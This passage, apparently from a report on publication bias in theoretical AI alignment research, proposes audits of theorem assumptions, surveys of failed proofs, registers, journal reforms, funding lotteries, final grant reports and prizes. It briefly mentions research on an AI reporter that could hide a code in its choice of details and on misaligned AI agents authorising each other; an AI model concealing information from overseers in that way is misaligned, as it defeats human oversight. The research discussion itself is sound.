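A published research agenda is another list that predates most of the results. The earlier table of MIRI's 2014 problems is a small example of a review based on such a list. It counts problems instead of papers, so a result like logical induction counts only once. In a few years, reviewers could use the UK AI Security Institute's list of open questions about debate in the same way.

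The method measures the share of problems solved, not the share of attempts that succeed. If about 40% of the problems on a list have been solved, each could have received one attempt with a 40% chance of success, or ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more attempt needs to know which happened. Agenda writers may also leave out problems they see no way to start on, which would make the list look easier than the field as a whole.

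Reviewers can also audit the assumptions of published theorems. For each theorem, they would list the premises, judge which of them real systems meet, and read a random sample of the papers that cite it. The share of those papers that mention the crucial premise, such as the debaters' unlimited computing power in the 2018 debate theorem, would show how far readers treat an idealised result as a solution.

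Language models could do much of the reading. In the political science study, trained graduate students missed features that were present more often than the model did, by about 17 percentage points. But false positives are a problem when a feature is rare. If 2% of papers report a failed proof, and a model finds them all but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about half of the papers it flags won't report one. People would have to check each flagged paper, and they would still have to judge whether a premise is realistic.

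### Asking about attempts that nobody wrote up

Only the researchers can report most failed proofs. A survey should ask about a specific problem and period, because a general question like "How many of your ideas have failed?" is unlikely to get useful answers. It could ask, for example, whether someone spent at least a month in 2024 trying to prove that a certain kind of agent would accept shutdown, and how the attempt ended. Judging by the economists' experiment, it may help to send each person a partly completed form listing their grant, its stated problem and any papers that seem to answer it.

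People forget failures and may describe the ones they remember too favorably. Those who have left the field are the hardest to reach and may have had the most failures, like Alice in John Wentworth's hypothetical example. A survey will therefore probably undercount failures, so the bounds above should include everyone who didn't reply.

Two incomplete lists of attempts can give a rough estimate of the total number, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose grant records contain 60 attempts on some set of problems, a separate survey turns up 50, and 20 are on both lists. The survey found a third of the attempts in the grant records. If it also found a third of the attempts missing from those records, there were about 150 in total, of which 60 are on neither list. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attempt more likely to be on the other. It probably does, since funded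 researchers are easier to find and survey, so the true total is probably higher than 150.

### Sweeps with a fixed budget

When a problem is precisely stated, a researcher can record every attempt as it happens instead of reconstructing the record later. Adamczewski and Bloom's test of AI models on 68 open Erdős problems, described earlier, takes this approach. In the fixed-budget run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five, or 7%. Both figures are correct, but only the 3% measures how many problems the model solved with a stated amount of effort.

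OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts is far bigger but less useful for detecting bias, because outsiders cannot match the manuscripts to a full list of the problems tried.

A sweep of 68 formal alignment problems would be cheap, costing at most about \$20,400 per model at the \$300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed. Finding 68 problems that are precise enough would be harder. Much of the work in this field is finding the right definition, as with logical induction, and a sweep can't test whether a machine can do that. A sweep would also measure how tractable the problems are for one AI system, which may be a poor guide to how tractable they are for people.

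### A study that someone could run

A small study could combine several of these methods. It would start with every grant for theoretical alignment research that a few funders made at least five years ago, so that results have had time to appear. If there were 60 grants, two reviewers could compare each application with the work that followed and send partly completed forms to the grantees.

Alongside the grants, the reviewers would need a sample of published theorems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) could provide a starting point, because its compilers processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum. The reviewers should draw from that whole pool, because the 800 or so links in the finished review are already a selection. Arb Research admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so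 the reviewers can use this sample to study how theorists present their successes. It will contain few of their failures, which the reviewers will have to find through the grants.

How reviewers choose papers matters as much as how they read them. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, by a researcher who is setting up a team to replicate AI safety experiments, compares looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, because people who set out to find some will come back with convincing stories. The team plans to favour papers that are influential, that other work depends on, or that seem unlikely to replicate, and is considering letting the community vote. This is a sensible way to decide which papers most need checking, but the share that fail would not be an estimate of the failure rate across the field.

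Suppose reviewers want to estimate how many of 300 theorem papers oversell an idealised result, and readers already suspect 30 of them. The reviewers check all 30 and find that 15 do. They also check a random 30 of the other 270 and find two. Pooling the two groups gives 17 out of 60, or 28%. But two out of 30 implies about 18 among the 270, so the right estimate is (15 + 18)/300, or 11%. The reviewers can therefore include the suspected papers, as long as they keep the groups separate and weight each by its size. They should also publish the list of sampled papers before anyone reads them, so that nobody can replace an unremarkable paper with a more striking one unnoticed.

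A random sample of 100 papers would give percentages accurate to within about ten points. If two reviewers each spent three hours per paper, and each grant took five hours, the study would take about 900 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work. This estimate is a guess, and reading proofs closely enough to find errors would take far longer. The reviewers should say in advance what evidence would count against the field having a problem. If the range for $a/b$ were narrow and close to 1, Jess Riedel's judgement that publication bias is a low priority for this kind of work would look right, at least for funded research.

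## Changing what gets published

People who email grantees years later to ask what became of their projects are reconstructing a record that nobody kept at the time. Journals could make some of this work unnecessary by changing what they accept. Psychologists have tried this more than most researchers, and their boldest reform is to accept a paper before the study's results are known.

### Preregistration and registered reports

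A researcher preregisters a study by posting a dated plan, with the hypotheses, method and analysis, to a public registry before collecting any data. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished paper. But nobody has to review the plan, a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull, and the researcher can still decide not to write up the study.

A registered report adds a promise of publication. It works in five steps:

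1. The authors submit their question, method and planned analysis to a journal before running the study.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan while the authors can still change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan.
4. The authors register the agreed plan and run the study.
5. Reviewers check the finished paper against the plan. They can object to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, but they can't reject the paper for its results or reopen the argument about its method.

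Authors may add analyses they thought of later, provided they label them as unplanned.

A parapsychology journal used a version of this format until 1992, but mainstream journals began offering it only in 2013. By about 2021, more than 300 journals offered it and had published 591 completed registered reports, an average of roughly two each.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021), the comparison mentioned in the opening section, is the best-known evidence that the format works. It found that results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

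The odds of success are about 0.8 to 1 in registered reports and 24 to 1 in ordinary papers. If registered reports show the true success rate of psychologists' hypotheses, the opening section's formula implies that a success is about 31 times as likely as a failure to appear in an ordinary paper. This is probably too high, because registered reports may test riskier hypotheses, and some of them repeat earlier studies that people already doubted. If the true success rate for hypotheses in ordinary papers is 60%, the ratio drops to 16, and at 80% it drops to 6. A bias is therefore very likely, but its size depends on that success rate, which nobody has measured.

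Registered reports reduce more than publication bias. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the gap may also reflect false positives, which become more common when researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked. That part of the benefit would not carry over to theorems.

AI researchers have largely gone without registered reports. Odd Erik Gundersen checked the top twenty AI journals for a column in a magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and found that none offered the format, at a time when a little over 250 journals did. Some of the reasons are practical. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with a single round of review, and someone with a new idea could lose the credit for it while reviewers study the plan. Gundersen still thought that AI journals should offer registered reports, partly because 81% of the research at top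 AI conferences is experimental.

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a database where researchers would register their experiments in advance, ideally with a linked journal that guaranteed to publish the results. Scher hoped this would stop people from repeating one another's failures. Automated researchers might also be able to read thousands of small negative results that no person has time for.

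But Scher concluded that a register "doesn't seem like a very good idea". It would work only if many researchers joined, and the people best able to review the entries might have better uses for their time. It could also point novices towards dangerous research, because topics that everyone had deliberately left out would show up as gaps. Scher suspected that this argument proves too much, since it counts against any clear map of the field. Easier measures, such as respected researchers speaking up for negative results, might achieve some of the same benefit.

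### What a theorist could register

Scher's proposal covers only experiments, and Gundersen wrote that "it makes no sense to register theoretical research". That seems right for full registered reports. Reviewers can judge an experiment in advance because a well-designed one is informative however it turns out. An attempt to prove a theorem may not be informative if it fails, and researchers who could describe their method well enough for reviewers to judge it would already have most of the proof. A journal that promised to publish the outcome anyway would often have to publish a paper with no useful results after six months of work.

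A plain register, with no promise of publication, could still help, because it would provide the list of attempts that alignment theory lacks. Someone working on the off-switch problem might enter the following:

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Is there a way to build a robot so that it never gains by disabling its off switch? |
| Assumptions counted as realistic | The human is wrong up to 10% of the time, asking her has a small cost, and the robot's beliefs about her may be badly mistaken |
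| Planned effort | Two people for six months |
| Stopping point | A proof either way, or the end of the six months |

The list of assumptions matters most because it settles in advance what would count as an answer. A theorem that assumes a human who never makes mistakes could still be good, but the register would list it as an answer to an easier question. The stopping date matters too, because without one an attempt would never be recorded as a failure.

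One objection is that mathematicians find proofs by changing the question. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built an account of mathematics around Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. A cube fits the formula, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But a square picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians responded by working out which solids the formula applies to, and they learned far more from that than they would have from just declaring it false. Logical induction also began with a changed question, when Garrabrant and colleagues replaced a standard of rationality that no real reasoner could meet.

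This would be a strong argument against holding theorists to their original question, but a register need not do that. Registered reports already let authors add unplanned analyses if they label them, and a theorist could similarly record what the project set out to prove, what it proved instead, and why it changed course. Suppose 40 teams register attempts, of which eight answer the question they registered, 14 prove something easier, and 18 get nowhere. Journals would then contain 22 theorems and perhaps no failures, while the register would show that 20% of the original questions were answered.

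The objection is stronger as a point about paperwork. Some theorists change their question every week, and none of them will file an amendment each time. A register would probably have to be limited to substantial projects, such as those with a grant, and to a single update at the end. It could also keep entries private until then, so that nobody has to reveal a good question to rivals. Entries could still be too vague. A plan to "understand corrigibility better" can't fail, so someone would have to read the entries and send the vague ones back.

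### The Alignment Journal and its second abstracts

The Alignment Journal has not announced a register. The opening section covers Jess Riedel's doubts about accepting papers before the results are known. The journal's main innovation addresses a different problem, which is that readers overestimate what some theorems show.

The journal grew out of a conference series called ILIAD. The organisers thought abstract, long-term work on alignment had no suitable venue, since machine learning conferences favour problems that people can study by experiment. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, their first issue contained nine papers from a 2024 conference with about 120 attendees. They assigned reviewers at random from the people who had submitted papers, so many reviewers read work outside their expertise, and the issue took more than eight months. For the second issue, in 2025, they offered about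 \$200 for a useful review and \$400 for an excellent one. They also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper another \$100 to write a second abstract, to appear beside the authors' own.

The Alignment Journal keeps both ideas. Its early plans included a suggested payment to reviewers of \$500 to \$2,000 per paper, and it now calls the second abstract a review summary. It also keeps the focus on foundations, declining without review most papers that present a benchmark, test a model's capabilities or report findings about a network's internals, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance.

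The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, an originator of infra-Bayesianism. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Victoria Krakovna, who also appear in earlier sections, are advisers. They know unusually well where such theorems stop applying, but some submissions will criticise or build on their own work.

The journal began inviting selected papers in early September 2026, and by 22 October it was open to everyone. Its home page lists manuscripts under review, including one about when misaligned AI agents can safely authorise one another's actions. It is too new to judge by what it has published.

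The second abstract is meant to help people decide whether to read a paper, and it includes the caveats. For example, Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's agent foundations team, wrote a paper on updateless decision theory, a proposal for how an agent should choose. He examines when an agent that follows the theory would want to rewrite itself. In his own abstract, Demski describes earlier proofs as not entirely satisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and offers a new attempt. In the second abstract, the reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warns that the new theorems rely on strong assumptions too, including that different instances of the agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Herrmann also notes that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use for deciding between them.

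If the first debate theorem had come with a summary like that, readers would have learned from it that both debaters needed unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues stated this in the paper, but a busy reader could miss it. The journal also requires authors themselves to present caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary.

Authors, however, have some influence over the reviewer's summary. Under the plans published before the launch, authors who can't get a change they want may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes neither it nor the summary. Every submission must already be available as a preprint, so the theorem would remain public without the reviewer's warning. Editors could also soften a harsh caveat to keep a good paper. Such cases may be rare, since the organisers saw very little conflict over the 2025 abstracts. The plans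 would also let reviewers post their own comments elsewhere. But authors are most likely to withdraw when the reviewer's criticism is most damaging.

The second abstract doesn't help with failed attempts, because only accepted papers have one. A journal for theory could even make the published record more lopsided. If theorems become easier to publish and failures do not, the ratio $a/b$ in the opening section's formula goes up. The journal does invite negative results, so this depends on whether authors submit any.

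The journal's list of manuscripts under review could help measure the bias. Outsiders will be able to work out which papers the journal considered but never published, and then compare the acceptance rates of solutions, impossibility theorems and reports of failure. The list won't cover attempts that nobody wrote up, which were the source of nearly all the bias among the survey experiments in the previous section.

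### Reporting a failure

Most researchers in other fields agree that failures are worth sharing, but most don't submit them to journals. *The positivity trap* (Winthrop, 2025) summarises a survey of over 11,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature. Of the researchers who had obtained null or inconclusive results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. Of those who submitted a paper based mostly on such results, 58% reported that a journal accepted it. Multiplying 30% by 58% suggests that only about one in six researchers with null or inconclusive results had them accepted by a journal.

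Among researchers who thought sharing null results was important but had not tried to share their own, the most common worry, at 69%, was that a journal would probably reject the paper, and 52% did not know which journal to send it to. Only 15% of all respondents knew of a journal that encourages such papers. The fear of rejection may be exaggerated, given the 58% acceptance rate, although people presumably submitted their strongest null results. Springer Nature also earns money from publishing papers, so it benefits from the conclusion that people should submit more. The Alignment Journal can easily help researchers who don't know where to send a paper by stating that it invites reports of failure.

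To be useful, a report of a failed attempt has to show that the attempt was competent. Scher makes this point about experiments, and it also applies to proofs. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some approach can solve a problem. If a team that would have found a working proof 80% of the time tries it and fails, the reader should lower that estimate to 17%. If the team would have found one only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%. When a report omits who tried, for how long and how far they got, readers can't tell how much to lower their estimate.

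The most informative reports also identify the step that failed. MIRI's corrigibility paper, for example, shows which requirement each proposal does not meet. A report is even more useful if it includes the smallest example in which the method fails, so that other researchers can test a new idea against it in an afternoon.

In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Sungmin Lee tentatively divides failures into those caused by a flawed method, those where a sound study gave a negative answer, and those where nobody can tell which happened. Lee thinks sound studies are almost always worth reporting, and flawed methods only when the mistake is common. In mathematics, a counterexample is like a sound study with a negative answer. But when a theorist runs out of ideas, nobody can tell whether the approach or the theorist was at fault. A full paper on each one would waste everyone's time, but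 a line in a register would be enough to count these attempts.

### What AI research tools read

Lee's main argument is that language models have made failed work more worth reporting. People used to have good reason to ignore failed work, because finding a record of it took more time than it was likely to save. Suppose a proof attempt takes 500 hours, and there is a 5% chance that somebody has already recorded why it fails. A search is then worth at most 25 hours. Reading years of forum posts and preprints by hand could easily take 40 hours, but a language model might do it in one.

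Writing the report is also more worthwhile when searching takes little time. A report that takes ten hours to write saves time on average if it has more than a 2% chance of saving someone else 500 hours. But the writer spends those ten hours for a stranger's benefit, so Lee expects little to change unless the people who hire and promote researchers start to value such reports.

Lee also argues that models trained on a literature full of successes will overestimate how often research succeeds. To test this, Lee proposes giving models the designs of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking them to predict the outcomes. That experiment remains a proposal, and Lee acknowledges that the paper presents no original evidence for its overall argument. Some related evidence comes from chemistry, where Toniato and colleagues found that a language model predicted reactions better after training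 on failed ones. But an abandoned proof, unlike a failed reaction, usually doesn't establish a definite fact.

*Dead Science Walking* describes how an automated research system could make the bias worse at each stage. A search for evidence about a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it, because their abstracts share its wording. A model then turns mixed evidence into a tidy story, and an automated reviewer scores the story higher for being fluent and novel. The paper assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together inflate the original bias by a factor of about 2.2. The multipliers are rough estimates based on related research, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

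The paper applies this factor to the null result gap from the opening section, and notes that the gap may be much smaller in parts of mathematics. For correct proofs the gap is close to zero, and multiplying it by 2.2 keeps it close to zero. But the gap leaves out failed attempts, so a research tool could get every theorem right and still greatly overestimate how tractable problems are.

Such a tool could also drop the assumptions. *Dead Science Walking* cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, in which language models' summaries of scientific research overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The models were nearly five times as likely as human summarisers to broaden a claim. A summary that turns "a robot defers to a human who never errs" into "an uncertain robot defers to humans" makes the same mistake. A reviewer's caveats would help only if the tool reads them and includes them in its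 summary.

The sources the tool can read may matter as much as how it summarises them. A tool that searched only peer-reviewed papers would find the successors to the 2018 debate theorem but miss the forum post that reported obfuscated arguments. It could then recommend a dishonest-proof protocol that people abandoned years ago. *Dead Science Walking* suggests that papers by automated systems should come with a card listing the sources the system used and how many failures those sources included. For alignment theory, the most useful entry would show whether the system had read the forums.

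### Barrier theorems

Complexity theorists have found a way to turn some failed methods into theorems. Their most famous open problem, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly answer every question for which it can quickly check a proposed answer. Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971. Most complexity theorists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

One natural method is diagonalisation, which constructs a problem that every fast program gets wrong on at least one input. Researchers had already used it to prove that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why it could not settle P versus NP on its own. They gave every program access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers a fixed set of questions in one step. Ordinary diagonalisation arguments don't depend on how programs work internally,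 so their conclusions would hold with any oracle. But Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

The oracle that makes them equal answers any question in PSPACE, the class that appears in the first debate theorem. It is so powerful that being able to check a proposed solution gives a program no further advantage. The other oracle hides at most one string of each length, and the problem is to say whether there is a hidden string of length $n$. Anyone who receives the string can check it with one question to the oracle. A program without it has to search, and at length 100 there are about $10^{30}$ possibilities, so even a million questions will almost certainly miss it. (The actual proof hides the strings so that each fast program is wrong somewhere.)

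Suppose someone proves that P and NP differ, using a method that works with every oracle. The same proof would show that they differ with the first oracle, but with that oracle they are equal. A proof by such a method that they are equal would fail in the same way with the second oracle. The theorem therefore rules out all such proofs, however many people have tried them, and the next person to attempt the problem knows that a successful method must fail with some oracles.

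Later barriers followed the same pattern. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich examined proofs from the 1980s, including one of Razborov's own, that certain simple circuits can't compute certain functions. They showed that a proof of the same type for general circuits would also break strong cryptography, so the method can't work if such cryptography exists, as most experts believe. Other researchers had found algebraic methods that avoid the 1975 barrier, but in 2008 Scott Aaronson, now an adviser to the Alignment Journal, and Avi Wigderson proved that those methods are not enough either.

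Unlike an impossibility theorem, a barrier leaves the original question open and shows only that a certain kind of argument can't answer it. Barriers are a good way to report failure because journals will publish them as theorems. But complexity theorists had the advantage of a question that has stayed the same for decades and methods that had already worked on easier problems, so they could say precisely what the methods had in common. They also had to prove the barrier, and a method that fails without such a proof can still go unrecorded.

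In alignment, the contest on eliciting latent knowledge provides one easy and one hard example of proving a barrier. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every example that people can label correctly, so any training method that scores reporters only by those answers must give both the same score. This argument is a complete proof that rules out the simplest family of methods. But the prizewinning entries also used other information, and ARC's counterexamples to them were informal. Turning the counterexample about coded answers into a barrier would first require an exact definition of what it means for a reporter to hide a code in its choice of details.

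## Changing how research is funded

Funders usually hear about a research attempt before it begins, whereas journal editors learn about it only if somebody writes it up. Funders can also attach conditions to their money, so they can influence both which problems people try and which failures become public. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from medicine and other large fields, and hardly any comes from mathematics.

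### How well reviewers judge proposals

The argument for several reforms is that grant review is weak. Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 if scores match no better than chance and 1 if they always match. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

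These values may make reviewers look worse than they are. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies with low agreement covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. An analysis of the full range found values of 0.6 or more. Reviewers apparently tell good proposals from bad ones more easily than they rank the good ones.

More reviewers help. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025), from a government team that studies how Britain funds research, describes a trial in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, which is about what averaging out independent errors would produce. If one reviewer's score has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ scores has reliability

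$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

A value of 0.4 for three reviewers implies that $r$ is about 0.18, and the formula then gives 0.67 for nine. Under the assumptions of the earlier section on the optimizer's curse, $R_k$ is also the share of a high score's lead that is real. (Prejudices that reviewers share raise their agreement without making the scores any more accurate.)

Nine reviewers per proposal would be a heavy burden for alignment theory. If 60 people apply and only 30 are qualified to review, each reviewer would have to read 18 proposals. Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that most factors linked to disagreement had small effects.

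Whether reviewers' scores predict good research matters more than whether reviewers agree. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that this link came from the top 2% of scores. From there down to the top 20%, the usual funding cut-off, scores predicted almost nothing. Such studies can follow only funded grants, so they leave out the proposals that reviewers liked least.

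Rejected conference papers offer a way round this, because their authors often publish them elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing those with the best average review scores would have given papers ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from the rejected papers. The scores were therefore still informative among rejected papers, at least about citations, which Wang could trace for about 70% of the papers.

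Wang also tested the reasoning behind the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017. After adjusting for the average score, Wang found that papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI also followed one enthusiastic review, but the funder had sought out that reviewer for their rare expertise. Wang's result is therefore a stronger argument against giving every panel member a ticket than against listening to a reviewer chosen for such expertise.

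### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen the proposals and the funder draws lots among some of those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) does this only to break ties. The SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* explains that someone seals the number of each tied proposal in an opaque capsule and draws the capsules from a clear bowl on camera. The first draw for project funding, in March 2021, affected only nine of 278 proposals.

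*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) estimates each proposal's rank, and the uncertainty around it, to decide which proposals are tied. Proposals of similar quality enter the draw if the uncertainty ranges for their ranks overlap the provisional funding line. In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021), an SNSF officer said that applicants generally accepted the draw. Some panel members worried at first about the foundation's reputation.

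The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to chance. Since 2022 its fellows have checked whether each small-grant application meets a quality threshold, and those that pass enter a draw with equal chances. About 60% pass, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards and 19% of applicants succeeded. If 60% passed again, applicants in the draw had a little under a one-in-three chance.

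The number of applications rose by about 70% after the change, from around 600 to more than 1,100. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used two of the academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and found a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This group's share of awards rose from 11% to 17%, mainly because its share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. Its share of awards was still two percentage points below its share of applications. A fair draw can't favour anyone, so this gap must come from the threshold or from luck.

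There is less evidence about the quality of the research. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, which funded risky ideas in science and engineering, let a jury choose some projects and drew others by lot from those the jury thought fundable. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the two groups had very similar publications, patents and career effects. But this is the foundation's own assessment, DORA's report gives no figures for it, and the programme made only 183 grants. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because it did not yet know how the research had turned out.

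A lottery also allows a fair comparison between people who received money and people who didn't. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used a New Zealand lottery to follow 88 health researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The interval includes both a substantial loss and a substantial gain. A lottery in alignment theory might need years of draws to include even 88 people.

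The UK Metascience Unit concluded from its own simulations and trials that the evidence doesn't yet show that partial randomisation is highly effective. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, did not list lotteries among the eight changes it is making to grant assessment from October 2026. Coe explains one objection in *Metascience comes of age*, which is that if a difference of 0.2 marks is too small to matter, a critic can ask why one mark or ten should matter. The Swiss method answers this reasonably by estimating the uncertainty from the reviews themselves.

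A lottery does discard some of what reviewers know. Take the invented example from the section on funders, in which experimental and theoretical proposals are equally good, worth 50 on average, but evaluators judge theory much less reliably. If the funder can support a tenth of the proposals in each field, the average value of those it funds is:

| | Experimental | Theoretical |
| --- | --- | --- |
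| Funding the top-scoring tenth | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| Drawing lots among the top-scoring half | 57.1 | 53.6 |
| Loss from drawing lots | 8.6 | 4.3 |

The loss from using a lottery instead of ranking is half as large in the field where the funder struggles to rank proposals. This is the main reason lotteries might suit a funder like Open Philanthropy, which said its evaluators might lack expertise on some theoretical work. But ranking still does better on average in that field, so a lottery has to make up the difference by saving reviewers' time or attracting good applicants who would otherwise not apply.

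John Wentworth would probably doubt that a lottery can fund alignment research well. Arguing against government funding for alignment, he predicted that money from people who can't judge the work would fill the field with projects that only look relevant, until competent researchers had trouble finding one another. Someone replied that most AI safety grantmakers already rely on superficial signs of quality, so spreading the money more evenly might not be much worse. Neither offered measurements. Wentworth's worry is greater when applications take little effort to prepare. According to the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*, four in five applicants to Innovate UK, a public funder of business innovation, now use generative AI to prepare their bids. An alignment lottery would at least have to limit each person to one entry.

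A funding lottery would also need a carefully chosen threshold for entry. If reviewers reject every proposal that can't show a likely route to success, Wentworth's hypothetical Alice won't reach the draw. Reviewers could instead ask whether the problem is clearly stated and whether the applicant has the skills to attempt it.

The rules of a funding lottery also affect which proposals win. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that giving every proposal above a threshold the same chance can fund a weak proposal ahead of a clearly better one. A funder can reduce this risk by approving the outstanding proposals before the draw, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) warns that under some designs, a tiny change in one review can turn a certain decision into an equal draw among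 all applicants.

### Final reports as a condition of payment

A funder could hold back the last part of a grant until the researcher reports what the project tried, what failed and why. UKRI already uses completion forms to collect data on outputs from Innovate UK's grantees, but a list of outputs can easily omit failures.

Clinical trials show how little a reporting duty may achieve without enforcement. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public register, normally within a year of collecting the main data, and has allowed fines of more than \$10,000 a day. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* that only 41% of more than 4,000 trials had met the deadline, and that 64% had posted results at all. The regulator had not yet fined anyone. A funder can enforce a reporting duty more easily by withholding a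 final payment, because it doesn't need to pursue anyone.

Its timing is also better than that of the economists described earlier, who tried to recover missing results years later. Someone finishing a grant still has the notes and remembers which ideas failed.

For a theory project, the report should state the question posed in the application, the hours spent on each main approach, and the step where each one failed. If the researcher proved a weaker result than planned, the report should state the stronger result too.

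Reports may be uninformative, because a grantee who hopes for another grant has good reason to describe a failed proof as "progress towards a better understanding". A funder can reduce this temptation by paying for a complete report whether or not the research succeeded, and by having someone who does not decide on renewals check it. If each report took ten hours to write and two to check, 60 grants would require 720 hours, or about five months of one person's work. Delayed payment would be hardest on independent researchers with no savings, so the amount withheld should be small.

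Some grantees, like MIRI, will have reasons to keep their work secret. For each attempt, the funder could publish one line giving the question, the effort spent and the outcome, and keep the technical details private. In the opening section's invented example, readers could work out the true success rate of 4% on core problems from 100 such lines. But outsiders couldn't check a secret solution, so the funder should mark it as unverified.

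### Longer grants judged on people

In the earlier example of short grants, 80% of researchers on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones had results at each renewal, and three rounds turned an even split into 64 to 1. If one grant instead covered all three rounds, and the chance of a result in each round were independent, about 99% of the first group and 49% of the second would have a result by the end. The ratio after that single renewal would be about 2 to 1.

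Wang describes a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso as the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. They compared biomedical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter NIH grants. The institute's researchers produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. However, the researchers were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of funding, and the institute's support brings prestige as well as time.

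The evidence from mathematics is only anecdotal. A researcher who disagreed with Wentworth about public money attributed France's success in pure mathematics to its many secure research posts, counting 13 Fields Medals for France and 15 for the much larger United States. France also has unusual elite schools, so the posts may not be the cause.

Long grants suit problems that nobody has yet defined well, including much of agent foundations, because the researcher can spend two years on a definition without missing a milestone. Funders who judge people instead of projects also don't have to ask for a plan that would nearly amount to the proof. But the choice of people then matters far more. In a small field, reviewers will know most of the candidates and may favor established researchers over newcomers. A ten-year grant also uses money that could have paid for five two-year attempts by different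 people.

Final reports are even more important for long grants than for short ones, because without one, years of work can fail with as little public explanation as MIRI's undisclosed project did.

### Prizes for solutions and refutations

A prize pays for a result, so the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. Prizes work best when the problem is precise and a solution is easy to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers \$1 million for P versus NP and will consider a proof in either direction. A prize for an alignment theorem should likewise pay as much for a proof that no solution exists as for a solution. The rules should also specify the permitted assumptions, or entrants will solve an easier problem.

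Smaller bounties could reward people who find errors or counterexamples. The three outsiders who corrected the theorem on prover-estimator debate became co-authors, but few critics can expect that.

Prizes make researchers bear the cost of failure, which discourages attempts on hard problems. Suppose an attempt costs someone \$50,000 in lost income. A \$100,000 prize covers that cost on average if the chance of success is 50%, but the prize would have to be \$1.25 million if the chance is 4%. If a funder offers \$200,000 for each problem, most people will try only those they expect to solve or have already almost solved in private. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge avoided much of this problem by paying for promising ideas that took days to develop.

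If an automated attempt costs the \$300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed, a \$200,000 prize is worth trying for when the chance of success is above 0.15%. AI systems might then make thousands of attempts at even very hard problems, as long as someone has stated them precisely. Most attempts would fail, and nobody would submit the failures. The funder could require people to register each attempt before it begins, and refuse to pay for solutions from unregistered attempts.

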